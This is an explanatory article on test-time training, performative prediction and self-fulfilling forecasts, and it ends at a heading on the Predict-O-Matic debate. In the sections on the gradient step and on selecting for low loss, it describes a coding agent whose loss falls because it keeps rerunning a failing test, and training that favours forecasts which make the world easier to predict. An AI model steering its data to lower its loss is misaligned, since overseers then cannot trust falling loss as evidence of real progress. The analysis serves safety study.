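# When a model's outputs shape the data it trains on at test time

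## How a deployed model can come to train on data it has influenced

Test-time training (TTT) is a machine-learning technique in which a model keeps updating some of its weights while it is in use. Weights are the numbers that determine how a neural network turns an input into an output, and developers normally leave them unchanged after training. Under TTT, the system measures how badly the model predicted each new stretch of input, then adjusts some weights so that the prediction would have been better. This measure of error, called the training loss, is self-supervised, meaning that it is calculated from the input itself and needs no human labels.

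Language models write text, and agents built on them run commands and edit files. Some of what they produce later comes back as input. A model that trains on this input is training on data it helped to make, and the training changes what it will produce next. This creates a difficulty because the loss then depends on both the weights and a part of the world that the weights affect.

### Frozen models and models that keep training

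Most deployed language models are frozen, meaning their weights no longer change. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, in *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), describes the usual order as training, freezing, evaluation and deployment, and adds that memory features don't change this order. When a chatbot recalls a user's name, software has looked up the name and added it to the model's context, the text it bases its next words on, without changing the weights.

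Suppose a user asks a coding agent to repair a failing test in a billing program. The agent writes out some reasoning, searches the code, opens files, edits one of them and runs the tests. A session log records the user's request, the agent's reasoning and commands, and the text the tools return. A frozen agent can use the log only while the log fits in its context. A TTT agent also trains on the log, making a small update to its weights after every thousand tokens or so (a token is a word or a piece of one).

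The usual loss is the one that trained the model in the first place, next-token prediction. If the model with weights $W$ gave probability $p_W(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ to the token that actually came at position $t$, given everything before it, then

$$\ell_t(W) = -\log p_W(x_t \mid x_{<t}).$$

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A token to which the model gave a probability of one half costs 0.69 nats, and a token at one in a hundred costs 4.6. The update is a step of gradient descent:

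$$W_t = W_{t-1} - \eta\,\nabla \ell_t(W_{t-1}).$$

For each adjustable weight, the gradient $\nabla \ell_t$ measures how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased. Subtracting the gradient, multiplied by a small learning rate $\eta$, from the weights makes the token that has just arrived more probable.

*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) uses a model without attention to show why this amounts to memory. A Transformer, the standard language-model architecture, uses attention to look back at earlier tokens. With attention removed, the model can predict each token only from the one immediately before it. When the update is switched on, the model predicts the second token from the first and takes a gradient step on its error. By the time it predicts the third token, its weights carry some information about the first, even though it can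 no longer see that token.

### From dynamic evaluation to End-to-End Test-Time Training

The idea predates its name. Krause, Kahembwe and colleagues (2017) credit it to a 2010 proposal by Tomas Mikolov and others, and develop it into a practical method in *Dynamic Evaluation of Neural Sequence Models*. They split a test text into short segments. For each segment in turn, they score the model and then take a gradient step on that segment. On WikiText-2, a standard set of Wikipedia articles, this lowered a strong model's perplexity (the exponential of its average loss) from 66.1 to 44.3.

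Krause and colleagues also noticed that the procedure could run while the model was generating text, which would make patterns in that text more likely to recur. They tested this with a model trained on Wikipedia data containing very little Spanish. After updating on 10,000 characters of Spanish, the model kept updating on its own output as it generated a 300-character continuation. It kept to Spanish words and invented Spanish-looking ones, whereas the frozen version soon switched to English.

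The term "test-time training" comes from work on images. In *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019) rotated an unlabelled picture by multiples of 90 degrees and trained the classifier to predict the rotation before using it to classify the picture. Their standard version discards the new weights after each picture. An online version keeps them for the next one, and it did even better on streams of blurred or noisy images. The online version makes a retained update, meaning a weight change that persists and so affects later outputs, and a feedback loop can't build up in the weights without one.

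*Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (2024), by Sun, Li and colleagues, moved the procedure inside the network. Each TTT layer contains its own small model, which trains on the sequence as the layer processes it. The paper distinguishes an inner loop, which updates these small models during use, from an outer loop, the ordinary training that shapes the rest of the network.

End-to-End Test-Time Training (TTT-E2E), which Tandon and colleagues published in December 2025, goes back to the plain next-token loss for the inner loop and changes the outer one. Dynamic evaluation started from a model trained to predict well if left frozen, with an average loss of $\ell_t(W_0)$ over its training text. TTT-E2E instead trains the starting weights $W_0$ to minimise

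$$\frac{\ell_1(W_0) + \ell_2(W_1) + \cdots + \ell_T(W_{T-1})}{T},$$

where $T$ is the length of the text in tokens and $W_1$, $W_2$ and so on are what the inner loop has made of $W_0$ after one token, after two, and so on. In other words, the outer loop rehearses test-time training on many documents and selects a starting point from which it goes well.

Tandon and colleagues update only the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the feed-forward parts of a Transformer, in the last quarter of its blocks. In their 760-million-parameter model, these fast weights total 88 million parameters across six of 24 layers. They keep attention fixed because changing it in the inner loop made the outer loop unstable. Each updated block also has a second MLP that stays fixed to protect what the model learned earlier. For efficiency and stability, they average the gradient over about a thousand tokens before each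 step, while attention covers the most recent eight thousand.

Their 3-billion-parameter model used longer texts about as well as a Transformer with attention over the whole text, and it processed a context of 128,000 tokens 2.7 times faster. It was much worse at exact recall, retrieving a passkey buried in a text of that length 6% of the time, compared with 99% for full attention. Yu Sun, who led the project, told VentureBeat to think of the model as "an RNN with a huge hidden state". An RNN is an older kind of network that carries a running summary forward. The comparison is fair for a model that returns to $W_0$ with every new document, but it is less reassuring for one that keeps its updates for weeks.

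### What recent methods do, and what products do

Much of the work in 2026 adds TTT to existing models. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reuses one matrix in each of several MLPs as the fast weights, so a developer can add TTT to a released model with some further training and no new layers. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (Ouyang, Cai and Hu, 2026) computes a single weight change from the user's prompt and restores the original weights after the model answers.

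*No Time Like the Present* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) updates an agent every five steps during a task, on household puzzles and real software bugs. The updates go into an adapter, a small add-on set of weights that resets after each task. In *Agentic-TTT* (2026), a policy learns when an update is worth making by comparing the result with the frozen model's answer and counting the computation it uses against it. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Liu, 2026), a 27-billion-parameter model inspects its graded answers and edits its weights by reasoning about them. This method uses no gradient, so it falls outside TTT as defined here, but the edits persist and raised the model's accuracy on unseen problems by 6.6 points.

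All of this is research, and as of December 2026 no widely used language-model product appears to take gradient steps on its users' input while serving them. The Oxford initiative wrote in January that continual learning at scale had not reached frontier models, and Liu still wrote in November that a language model "is trained once and frozen".

Companies advertise systems that learn on the job, but "learning" can mean several things. The newsletter Gradient Flow, in *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?*, counts saved memories and revised instructions as continual learning, along with changed weights. The startup Noeri, in *The plural of intelligence*, offers businesses AIs that "keep learning from real work". Two of the TTT-E2E researchers, Yejin Choi and Carlos Guestrin, wrote the startup's vision statement. Noeri mentions refined skills, better tools and upgraded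 models, which leaves open whether any weights change during use.

Baseten, which hosts models for other firms, comes closer by logging every request a model serves as material for the next training run. Its pipeline takes about an hour from end to end. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classes this kind of process as offline training, since the improvement arrives only with a new version. A model's outputs can still enter its training data this way, but the loop is slower, with a release between updates.

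### The links of the loop

To train on data it has influenced, a model must first produce an output that affects a later input. The training rule must then select that input for the loss. Finally, the system must retain the resulting update, and the changed weights must produce a different output than the old weights would have.

Suppose the coding agent writes early in its session that the fault is probably in the date parser. The training rule uses the whole log, so this sentence becomes part of the next chunk, and the agent keeps the weights produced by the gradient step. The agent is now somewhat more likely to mention the date parser, and very probably also more likely to run the commands that tend to follow such remarks. It opens the parser's source files, which adds their code to the log, and the next gradient step trains on that code. Neither step's loss measures whether the guess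 was right.

Cutting any one link breaks the loop. A frozen copy of the model could write the log while a second copy trained on it, so training never affected later text. The agent could train only on the user's request and the files as they were at the start, or it could discard each update. The online image classifier of Sun and colleagues keeps every update but still has no closed loop, because its label for one picture does not affect which picture comes next.

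A frozen agent is also affected by feedback, because a wrong guess influences what it writes for as long as the guess stays in the context. Luo, Li and Ghanem (2026), in *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training*, call this effect "reading" and the retention of an update "writing". Unlike reading, writing still affects the model after the text has left the context. In their experiments on long streams of self-generated text, writing later made the model worse at predicting human-written passages.

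A model can train on its own words even if its weights are reset after each answer. The method of Ouyang and colleagues resets the weights this way, but if an answer becomes part of the next prompt, the model then trains on that answer, starting from the original weights.

### Three routes from output to input

The most direct way is for the model to train on tokens it generated itself. In TTT-E2E, the model takes a gradient step each time it has generated a batch of about a thousand tokens, then continues with the new weights. Tandon and colleagues checked this on 8,000-token continuations of book passages and found the text reasonable. They also suggest deliberately training on self-generated text, such as a rephrased version of what the model has just processed. For the coding agent, the generated text consists of its reasoning and its commands.

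Observations provide a second route. Wang and colleagues compare three sources of training text for an agent: its own latest message, the environment's latest reply, and a progress summary written by a separate model call. The environment's reply is partly outside data, because a test suite, for example, generates its own report. But the agent chose which tests to run, and if it edits a file and reopens it, the observation contains its own code word for word. The degree of influence therefore varies from line to line within one log, so a rule that sorts text by sender will misclassify some of it.

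The third route runs through public sources. The agent's code goes into a shared repository, its explanation goes into documentation or onto a forum, and a later session retrieves them. Tandon and colleagues mention a stock example of continual learning in which a developer updates a chatbot every hour with new knowledge from the Internet. If people post that chatbot's answers online, some of the new knowledge will come from the chatbot itself. This route is slower than the others and mixes the model's text with other people's. Controls that operate on a single session don't cover it, because the text may return to a different copy of the model months later, with no sign of where it came from.

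### What the gradient step leaves out

The data is fixed in every step of test-time training. When the system computes $\nabla \ell_t(W_{t-1})$, the chunk of log already exists, and the gradient indicates only which change to the weights would have predicted that text better. It contains no term for the effect of the weights on the text.

The process as a whole does have such an effect. Write $D(W)$ for the distribution of data that arises when a model with weights $W$ is in use (theorists call $D$ the distribution map). The expected loss then has two places for weights,

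$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D(W)}\big[\ell(W'; x)\big],$$

where $W$ are the weights that helped to produce the data and $W'$ are the weights under test. A gradient step improves $W'$ with $W$ held still. Then the system deploys the result, $W'$ takes the place of $W$, and the data shift. Nothing in the step guarantees that the shift is small or that it goes in a helpful direction.

So the coding agent's loss can fall from one chunk to the next because the agent has learned how the billing program works, or because its log has become easier to predict as it keeps running the same test and getting the same error message. If it gives each token of that message a probability of 0.99, the loss is only about 0.01 nats per token, even though the agent is stuck. Nothing in the gradient step represents this outcome, so the step does not target it, but the loss rewards it as much as it rewards understanding.

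The outer loop of TTT-E2E does not change this. It trains on documents that other people have already written, so it favours starting weights that adapt well to a text and does not reward making the text easier to predict. An outer loop that scored models on streams they had helped to produce could reward that too.

A falling training loss is therefore weak evidence about a model inside a closed loop. As Luo and colleagues point out, lower loss on a chunk shows that the update fits the chunk it came from, but is weak evidence about other text. Distinguishing the two reasons for the falling loss requires independent data, meaning inputs whose content the model's outputs did not influence. For the coding agent, a source file last edited before the session began would work.

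## Performative prediction: when repeated updates converge and when they diverge

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, studied the case where the weights that help to produce the data are also the weights under test. They had decisions about people in mind. A bank that rates an applicant as a poor risk charges more interest, for example, and the higher rate makes a default more likely. They define the performative risk of a model as its expected loss on the data that its own deployment produces,

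$$\mathrm{PR}(W) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D(W)}\big[\ell(W; x)\big],$$

where $D$ is the distribution map from weights to data. Later work uses this definition to find out when repeated updates settle down and when they run away. Most of the results concern models far simpler than a language model, so their conditions matter as much as their conclusions.

### Stable models and optimal models

A model with weights $W_S$ is performatively stable if no other model fits its data better:

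$$W_S = \arg\min_{W'} \, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D(W_S)}\big[\ell(W'; x)\big].$$

Retraining a performatively stable model on the data it produces returns the same weights. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk, which is a model's expected loss on the data it would itself produce.

Perdomo and colleagues show that the stable forecast can differ from the optimal one, using a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose that the coin lands heads 70% of the time when the forecast is 50%, and that each percentage point added to the forecast raises the true chance of heads by a quarter of a point. The stable forecast is 76.7%, because it matches the chance of heads it produces. The optimal forecast under squared error is 90%, although the coin then lands heads only 80% of the time. The higher forecast makes the coin more predictable, and this reduces the error by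 more than the overstatement increases it. The average squared error is 0.170 at the optimal forecast and 0.179 at the stable one.

*Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) distinguishes two ways to lower performative risk. Learning means fitting the current data better, and steering means moving the data to a distribution where the loss is lower. For example, a coding agent is learning when it comes to understand the billing program, and steering when it keeps repeating the same failing test.

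The survey compares stable points to echo chambers because the data at these points never contradict the model. A developer can check for stability using only data from the deployed model. Checking for optimality is harder because it requires the data that other models would have produced.

### The two terms of the gradient

Write $q_W(x)$ for the probability of data $x$ when the model with weights $W$ is in use. The performative risk is then the sum, or integral, of $\ell(W;x)\,q_W(x)$ over all possible data. Both factors depend on $W$, so the product rule gives two terms. Since $\nabla q_W = q_W \nabla \log q_W$, both are averages over the model's own data:

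$$\nabla \mathrm{PR}(W) = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \ell(W; x)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(W; x)\,\nabla \log q_W(x)\big].$$

The first term measures how the loss would change if the data stayed as they are, and the second measures how it would change because the data shift. Descending along the second term makes high-loss data rarer.

Because its data are already fixed, a test-time training step samples only the first term, and any steering is a side effect.

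For example, suppose a model emits a single token, A with probability 0.9 or B with probability 0.1, and then trains on it. Its performative risk is the entropy of its output, about 0.33 nats. The first term of the gradient is exactly zero, because the frequent small updates towards A cancel the rare large updates towards B on average. The second term is about −2.2 per unit of probability, so descending the full gradient would push the model towards always emitting A, where its loss is zero. Test-time training follows only the first term, so on average it doesn't push the model towards either token.

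Some methods estimate both terms. *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (2021) starts with ordinary gradient steps, observes how the data respond, and then adds an estimate of the second term to each update. *Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift* (2024) analyses the direct estimate, loss times $\nabla \log q_W$, and finds that it becomes less reliable as the model's influence grows.

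For an agent's session log, the direct estimate doesn't require knowing how the tools work. The weights affect the log only through the tokens the model wrote, so $\nabla \log q_W$ depends only on the probabilities of those tokens. Reinforcement learning uses the same formula, with a reward in place of the negative loss. Omitting the second term is therefore a choice of training rule, and a developer who rewarded an agent for low prediction loss would include it. The public route, where the model's text returns through a forum or a repository, is harder to estimate because much of the influence is missing from the log.

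### When retraining settles down

An update that follows only the first term can converge to a stable model, but nothing pushes it toward an optimal one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) points out that a stable model can have very high performative risk.

Perdomo and colleagues began with full retraining, where each round finds the best possible weights for the data that the last model produced. They proved that the weights converge to a unique stable point if

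$$\frac{\varepsilon L}{\gamma} < 1.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the sensitivity of the data to the model. If the weights of two models are a distance $r$ apart, their data distributions are at most $\varepsilon r$ apart in earth mover's distance, which is the least average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. The smoothness $L$ limits how much the loss gradient changes when a data point moves. The strong convexity $\gamma$ is the minimum curvature of the loss. The higher this curvature, the less a change in the data shifts the point where the loss is lowest.

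If retraining starts from two models a distance $r$ apart, the data they produce are at most $\varepsilon r$ apart. At any given weights, the two loss gradients then differ by at most $L\varepsilon r$, so the minima of the two losses, which are the retrained models, are at most $L\varepsilon r/\gamma$ apart. If $L\varepsilon/\gamma$ is 0.5, the distance at least halves each round and is below a thousandth of its original size after ten rounds.

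Retraining can fail if any of these assumptions is missing. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the model is a single number between 0 and 1, trained to match an outcome that is 0 if the number is at least one half and 1 otherwise. Each retraining sets the number to the last outcome, which flips the next outcome, so the number alternates between 0 and 1 forever. The sensitivity condition fails here because a tiny change in the number near one half can switch the outcome between 0 and 1.

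When the model's influence on the data is weak compared with the curvature of the loss, a stable model is a reasonable substitute for an optimal one. Perdomo and colleagues proved that, for losses that do not change too abruptly with the data, stable and optimal weights differ by at most a constant times $\varepsilon/\gamma$, the ratio of influence to curvature. The poor stable models in *Outside the Echo Chamber* arise when this ratio is large.

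### Deploying every step

A model under test-time training never retrains fully before its new weights go into use. Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*, compared two schedules for gradient steps. Under "lazy deploy", the system takes many steps on data from one model before it deploys the result. Under "greedy deploy", it deploys after every step:

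$$W_k = W_{k-1} - \eta_k \nabla \ell(W_{k-1}; x_k), \qquad x_k \sim D(W_{k-1}).$$

This is the test-time training update for a model that trains on its own output, except that the step size $\eta_k$ changes. Baseten's retraining pipeline has a release between updates, so it is closer to lazy deploy.

Greedy deploy converges under the same condition as full retraining, provided the step size shrinks at a suitable rate. After $k$ steps, the expected squared distance from the stable point is at most proportional to $1/k$. Feedback reduces the effective curvature from $\gamma$ to $\gamma - \varepsilon L$, so convergence slows as $\varepsilon L/\gamma$ approaches 1. In simulations, greedy deploy did better when feedback was weak, and lazy deploy when it was strong.

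One of the simulations also shows how far feedback can move a stable point. The model publishes an estimate of a mean that is 10 without feedback and rises by $\varepsilon$ for each unit of the estimate. The stable estimate is $10/(1-\varepsilon)$, which is 12.5 when $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 and 100 when it is 0.9. Each matches the mean of the data it produces, so a deployed model can converge and predict accurately far from where it would have been without feedback.

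### A stream with memory and outside drift

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic theory as one in which the environment reacts to each model as if it were the first one deployed. But a coding agent's environment retains the effects of earlier versions of the agent. If the agent broke a file an hour ago, the file stays broken after the weights have changed.

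Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, let the next data distribution depend on the previous one as well as on the model:

$$d_t = \mathrm{Tr}(d_{t-1}; W_t).$$

In the stateful setting, equilibrium requires a model and a distribution that leave each other unchanged. The condition for convergence is stricter than in the memoryless setting: $\varepsilon(1 + L/\gamma) < 1$, where $\varepsilon$ measures sensitivity to both the model and past data. If $L$ equals $\gamma$, the memoryless condition holds for any $\varepsilon$ below 1, but the stateful condition holds only for $\varepsilon$ below one half.

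They give an example where the gap between the two conditions matters. The next outcome is $1 + \varepsilon d + \varepsilon W$, where $d$ is the last outcome and $W$ is the model's prediction. Retraining sets $W$ equal to $d$, so each change in the prediction is $2\varepsilon$ times the previous one. At $\varepsilon = 0.6$ the memoryless condition holds, but each change is 1.2 times the previous one, so the predictions grow without limit.

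One remedy is to keep using the same model until the data have settled, and then retrain. Brown and colleagues proved that this also converges, though their bound on the number of rounds is worse than for retraining every round. Test-time training instead changes the weights while earlier weights are still affecting the data stream.

Data can also change for reasons unrelated to the model. Users bring new problems, and colleagues edit the same repository. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, model this as a mixture,

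$$D_t(W) = (1 - s_t)\,D(W) + s_t P_t,$$

where $P_t$ is the outside distribution at time $t$ and $s_t$ is its share of the data. The contraction ratio becomes $(1 - s_t)\,\varepsilon L/\gamma$. If half the data come from outside, retraining can tolerate twice the sensitivity.

But if the outside data drift, the stable point drifts too. Lee and Zrnic bound how much more total loss retraining incurs than the moving stable points do, and this bound grows with the distance those points travel. Outside data therefore help most when they change slowly. An agent that receives a stream of unrelated tasks has weaker feedback, but its updates may always fit the previous task rather than the current one.

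### When the model's influence is the larger part

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) considers the case where most of what the model observes is its own influence. Its example is a video platform that predicts how long people will watch. Let $f^*$ be a video's quality and $f_t$ the platform's prediction in round $t$. The platform displays videos with high predictions prominently, which raises their watch time, so the average watch time is $\alpha f^* + \beta f_t$, where $\alpha$ is the strength of the outside signal and $\beta$ is the strength of the feedback.

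Each round, the platform chooses the prediction that minimises squared error plus a penalty of $\delta$ times the squared prediction. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$f_{t+1} = \frac{\alpha f^* + \beta f_t}{1 + \delta}.$$

The fixed point is $\alpha f^*/(1 + \delta - \beta)$. Each round of retraining multiplies the gap between the prediction and this point by $\beta/(1+\delta)$, so retraining from any other starting point converges if and only if $|\beta| < 1+\delta$.

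With $\alpha = 0.1$, $\beta = 0.9$ and no penalty, the model's influence has nine times the weight of quality, yet the fixed point is exactly $f^*$. The gap between the model and $f^*$ shrinks by a tenth each round and falls below a tenth of its original size after 22 rounds. For a single number under squared loss, $\beta$ corresponds to $\varepsilon L/\gamma$, so the older condition implies convergence here too. Hardt also describes where the process ends up. It recovers $f^*$ exactly because $\alpha$ and $\beta$ add up to 1. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, retraining settles at a fifth of $f^*$.

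If $\beta$ rises to 1.2, retraining diverges. If a platform's predictions start at zero, they pass the true quality $f^*$ in the seventh round and exceed $18f^*$ by the twentieth. There is still a stable point at $-f^*/2$, but each round moves the prediction further from it.

Adding a penalty of $\delta = 0.5$ restores convergence by reducing the multiplier to $1.2/1.5 = 0.8$. The predictions settle at only one third of $f^*$ but still rank the videos correctly. Hardt stresses that this preserves the direction of the signal but not its size. In terms of the earlier condition, the penalty adds curvature.

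Hardt's penalty pulls predictions towards zero. A language model developer would more plausibly pull the model towards its starting version, $f_0$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, $\beta = 0.9$ and $\delta = 0.5$, the same algebra then gives a resting point of one sixth $f^*$ plus five sixths $f_0$. The model does not diverge, but it keeps five sixths of its original error, and retraining with no penalty would have removed all of it.

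### Mixing real and self-generated text

Hardt applies the same reasoning to language models that train repeatedly on a mixture of real and self-generated text. Let $P_t$ be the model's next-token probabilities in a given context, $P^*$ the probabilities in real text, and $\lambda_t$ the self-generated share of the training data. If each round fits its data perfectly, the new model equals the mixture:

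$$P_{t+1} = (1 - \lambda_t)P^* + \lambda_t P_t.$$

Subtracting $P^*$ from both sides shows that each round multiplies the gap between the model and real text by $\lambda_t$. The gap shrinks to 45% of its original size after three rounds with self-generated shares of 50%, 90% and 100%.

If all the text is the model's own, $\lambda_t$ is 1 and the model should not change. In the example with tokens A and B, the first term is zero, so a single gradient step also leaves the model unchanged on average, although chance errors in a finite sample will still move the weights. The order of real and generated data should also make no difference, because a product does not depend on the order of its factors. An experiment can check this by training identical copies of a model on the same batches in different orders.

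A small share of real text is enough for convergence, and that share can shrink over time. If it is 1/2 in the first round, then 1/3, then 1/4 and so on, the gap still goes to zero. If it falls faster, as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half of the gap never closes. Hardt's general rule is that the gap goes to zero only if the real shares add up to infinity or some round uses only real text.

If developers keep all the old data and retrain on the growing pool, the gap closes much more slowly. When a tenth of the data added each round is real, halving the gap eventually takes about a thousand times as many rounds as have already passed, compared with seven rounds when training only on the newest mixture. Keeping old data also makes the order of additions matter. If developers start with 100 units of old data, then add 100 real units and 100 generated ones, half of the gap remains when the real data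 come first and two thirds when the generated data come first. Test-time training is closer to training only on the newest mixture, because it keeps no such pool and trains on the newest text.

### What fails for neural networks taking small steps

Neural networks violate the convexity assumption. Their loss has many low points and flat directions, so no positive $\gamma$ satisfies the contraction condition. Li and Wai (2024), in *Stochastic Optimization Schemes for Performative Prediction with Nonconvex Loss*, proved a weaker result for greedy deploy with smooth, non-convex losses. The process approaches weights at which the average gradient on the model's own data is near zero, with a remaining bias proportional to the gradient noise and the sensitivity. The average update is small at these weights, but other weights may fit much better.

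The distance between two networks' weights is also a poor measure of how differently they affect the data, since networks with very different weights can behave alike. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) therefore makes the data depend on a network's predictions instead of its weights. This assumption suits language models, whose readers see only the text, but the paper studies full retraining, which a single gradient step does not approximate.

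*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) removes every condition on how the data respond to the model. Its result covers any "no-regret" algorithm, one whose average loss over a long run ends up no worse than that of the best fixed model in hindsight. If a system picks at random among all the versions such an algorithm has produced, the mixture is approximately stable, and the approximation improves as the run gets longer. Greedy gradient descent is no-regret when the loss is convex. A single stable model may not exist, and even where one does, finding it can be PPAD-hard, so computer scientists expect no efficient general method. The result is encouraging about runaway feedback, but it does not cover a test-time training agent, which has a non-convex loss and always runs its latest weights.

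Hardt's language-model result has a different weakness, since it assumes that the model fits its data perfectly in every context. One step on a thousand tokens moves the model only a small part of the way to that fit. If each step closes 1% of the distance to the training data, and the model generated 90% of that data, the gap between the model and the source of the other 10% shrinks by 0.1% per step and takes about 700 steps to halve. Both predictions still hold as long as every step closes the same fraction of the distance. They are less certain when contexts share weights, as they do in any neural network. An update on error messages can then change predictions about ordinary prose, and a later update can undo an earlier one, so the order of the data may matter after all.

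Perdomo and colleagues' finite-sample guarantee also requires a number of samples that grows exponentially with the dimension of the data, which is far too many for text. The guarantee for greedy deploy avoids this requirement, but it needs the step size to shrink over time. Hardt shows for squared loss that a constant step size can leave a lasting error around the fixed point, and his bound on this error grows with the step size.

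Errors also carry over between rounds, because a chance error in one update changes the data for the next. Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, found that ordinary confidence regions, which account for only the current round's sampling noise, can miss the stable point much more often than their stated error rate implies. One of their test cases was a language-model router, which chooses which model answers a query and then trains on the results.

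A sample can also be biased toward the model's own predictions. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study models whose predictions alter both the sample they train on and the wider population. In the worst case, the sample changes to match the predictions while the population changes to contradict them. Similarly, a coding agent's log could fill with evidence for the agent's guess about the date parser, even if the same guess would fail in almost any other repository.

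## Self-fulfilling forecasts and whether a predictor seeks them

In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for a false belief that comes true because people act on it. Economists soon asked whether anyone could publish a correct forecast of something that reacts to forecasts. Their answer relies on the idea behind performative stability, which is that a forecast can match the data it produces. This answer doesn't explain how a learner would come to publish such a forecast. The learner might gradually reach one while fitting past data, or its training might favour forecasts that make the world easier to predict.

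### The bank run

Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, imagined a solvent bank in 1932. A rumour spreads that the bank is failing, and some depositors queue to withdraw their money. Others see the queue and join it, and by the end of the second day the bank has failed. Merton called the result "a reign of error", because anyone who repeated the rumour can cite the failure as proof that they were right from the start.

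Merton's main example was a real case from the United States, where many white trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions on the grounds that they broke strikes. Thousands of the excluded workers, with few other jobs open to them, then took work from employers whose staff were on strike. Counting strikebreakers would have supported the unionists' belief. Merton instead looked at industries where unions had begun to admit Black members, and found that Black strikebreakers had virtually disappeared there.

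*Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction* (King and Mertens, 2023) recounts a famous experiment on the same effect. Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson told teachers at an elementary school that a test had identified pupils who were about to make unusual progress. In fact, they had picked about a fifth of the children at random. Eight months later, those children had gained significantly more in IQ than the others. Because the choice was random, the forecast contained no information about the pupils, so the difference came from people's response to it. Later reviewers have cautioned against overstating the size of the effect.

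A published forecast can also prevent its own outcome, which Merton called a "suicidal prophecy". Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give the example of a traffic service that predicts a clear road and so draws drivers onto it.

### When a public forecast can be correct

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that this kind of reaction made economic forecasting impossible with theory and statistics alone. Grunberg and Modigliani disagreed in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), as did Herbert Simon in a paper on election forecasts the same year. They distinguished a private forecast, which nobody acts on, from a public one, and asked when a public forecast could still come true.

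Suppose a candidate would win 52% of the vote if nobody published a forecast, and each point above 50% in a published forecast adds 0.2 points to the candidate's share. If a forecaster publishes 52%, the forecast will be wrong because the candidate will get 52.4%. A published forecast of 52.5% will be correct, since it raises the candidate's share to exactly 52.5%.

The general argument needs only a continuous function $R$ that gives the outcome $R(P)$ when the published forecast is $P$, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. At $P = 0$ the outcome cannot be below the forecast, and at $P = 1$ it cannot be above it. Because $R$ is continuous, $R(P) - P$ must therefore equal zero for some $P$. Any such $P$ is called a fixed point, and a forecast of that value is correct after publication. For forecasts of several quantities at once, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees a fixed point under the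 analogous conditions.

Knowing that a correct forecast exists does not help much in finding it. Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that the forecaster must know $R$, including how far people will believe the forecast. Jordan (1980) found in *On the predictability of economic events* that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist in an otherwise well-behaved economy unless the forecaster uses a very narrow class of data.

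Palacio-Vera also shows that the main obstacle to a correct public forecast depends on how people react to what they expect others to do. In a model where some people do the opposite, as drivers avoiding traffic do, the main obstacle is making a correct private forecast. If everyone copies what they expect others to do, as in a bank run, a fully believed public forecast can come true even where no correct private forecast was possible, so the main obstacle is the forecaster's credibility.

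### Drifting to a fixed point

Suppose that the chance of an event, given a published forecast $p$, is

$$g(p) = 3p^2 - 2p^3.$$

The fixed points are 0, 0.5 and 1. Between them, the reaction moves the event's chance further from 0.5 than the forecast. A forecast of 0.45 gives the event a chance of about 0.43, and a forecast of 0.55 gives it about 0.57.

A learner might publish a forecast for a large batch of such events, observe what fraction of them happen, and use that fraction as its next forecast. If it starts at 0.45, its next forecasts are 0.43, 0.39, 0.34, 0.26, 0.17, 0.08 and 0.02, and the eighth is below 0.001. If it starts at 0.55, its forecasts move toward 1 by the same steps. In both cases the learner is correcting its last error, but each new forecast changes how often the events happen. It does this without comparing possible forecasts or representing its own influence.

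The slope of $g$ determines which fixed points attract a learner. At 0.5 the slope is 1.5, so each round multiplies a nearby forecast's distance from 0.5 by about 1.5. At 0 and 1 the slope is zero, so nearby forecasts quickly converge to those points.

A learner that takes small steps behaves similarly on average. If it moves its forecast by a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards each outcome, counting the event as 1 and its absence as 0, the average move is

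$$\eta\,\big(g(p) - p\big) = \eta\,p(1-p)(2p-1),$$

which is negative below 0.5 and positive above it. Individual runs can differ. With $\eta = 0.1$ and a forecast of 0.45, the average move is only a quarter of a percentage point, while a single outcome moves the forecast by about five points. Luck could easily carry this learner across 0.5 and on to 1.

### Selecting for low loss

Suppose a developer tries many fixed forecasts, each in its own copy of this world, and keeps the one with the lowest average loss. A forecast of 0 has no loss because the event then never happens, and a forecast of 1 has none because the event always does. A forecast of 0.5 is just as accurate, since the event then happens half the time, but its average loss is 0.69 nats per event, so the developer discards it.

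In this example, 0.5 has the highest average loss of any forecast. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves more generally that a predictor's probabilities can match the outcomes they produce even when its performative risk is as high as possible.

The developer's procedure seeks self-fulfilling forecasts, in the sense that it favours a forecast because publishing it lowers the loss. The learners in the previous example only drift to them. The final forecast may not show which process produced it, since a drifting learner that started at 0.45 and a procedure that selects for low loss can both end at 0. A better test uses a case where the two processes lead to different forecasts.

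### The Predict-O-Matic debate

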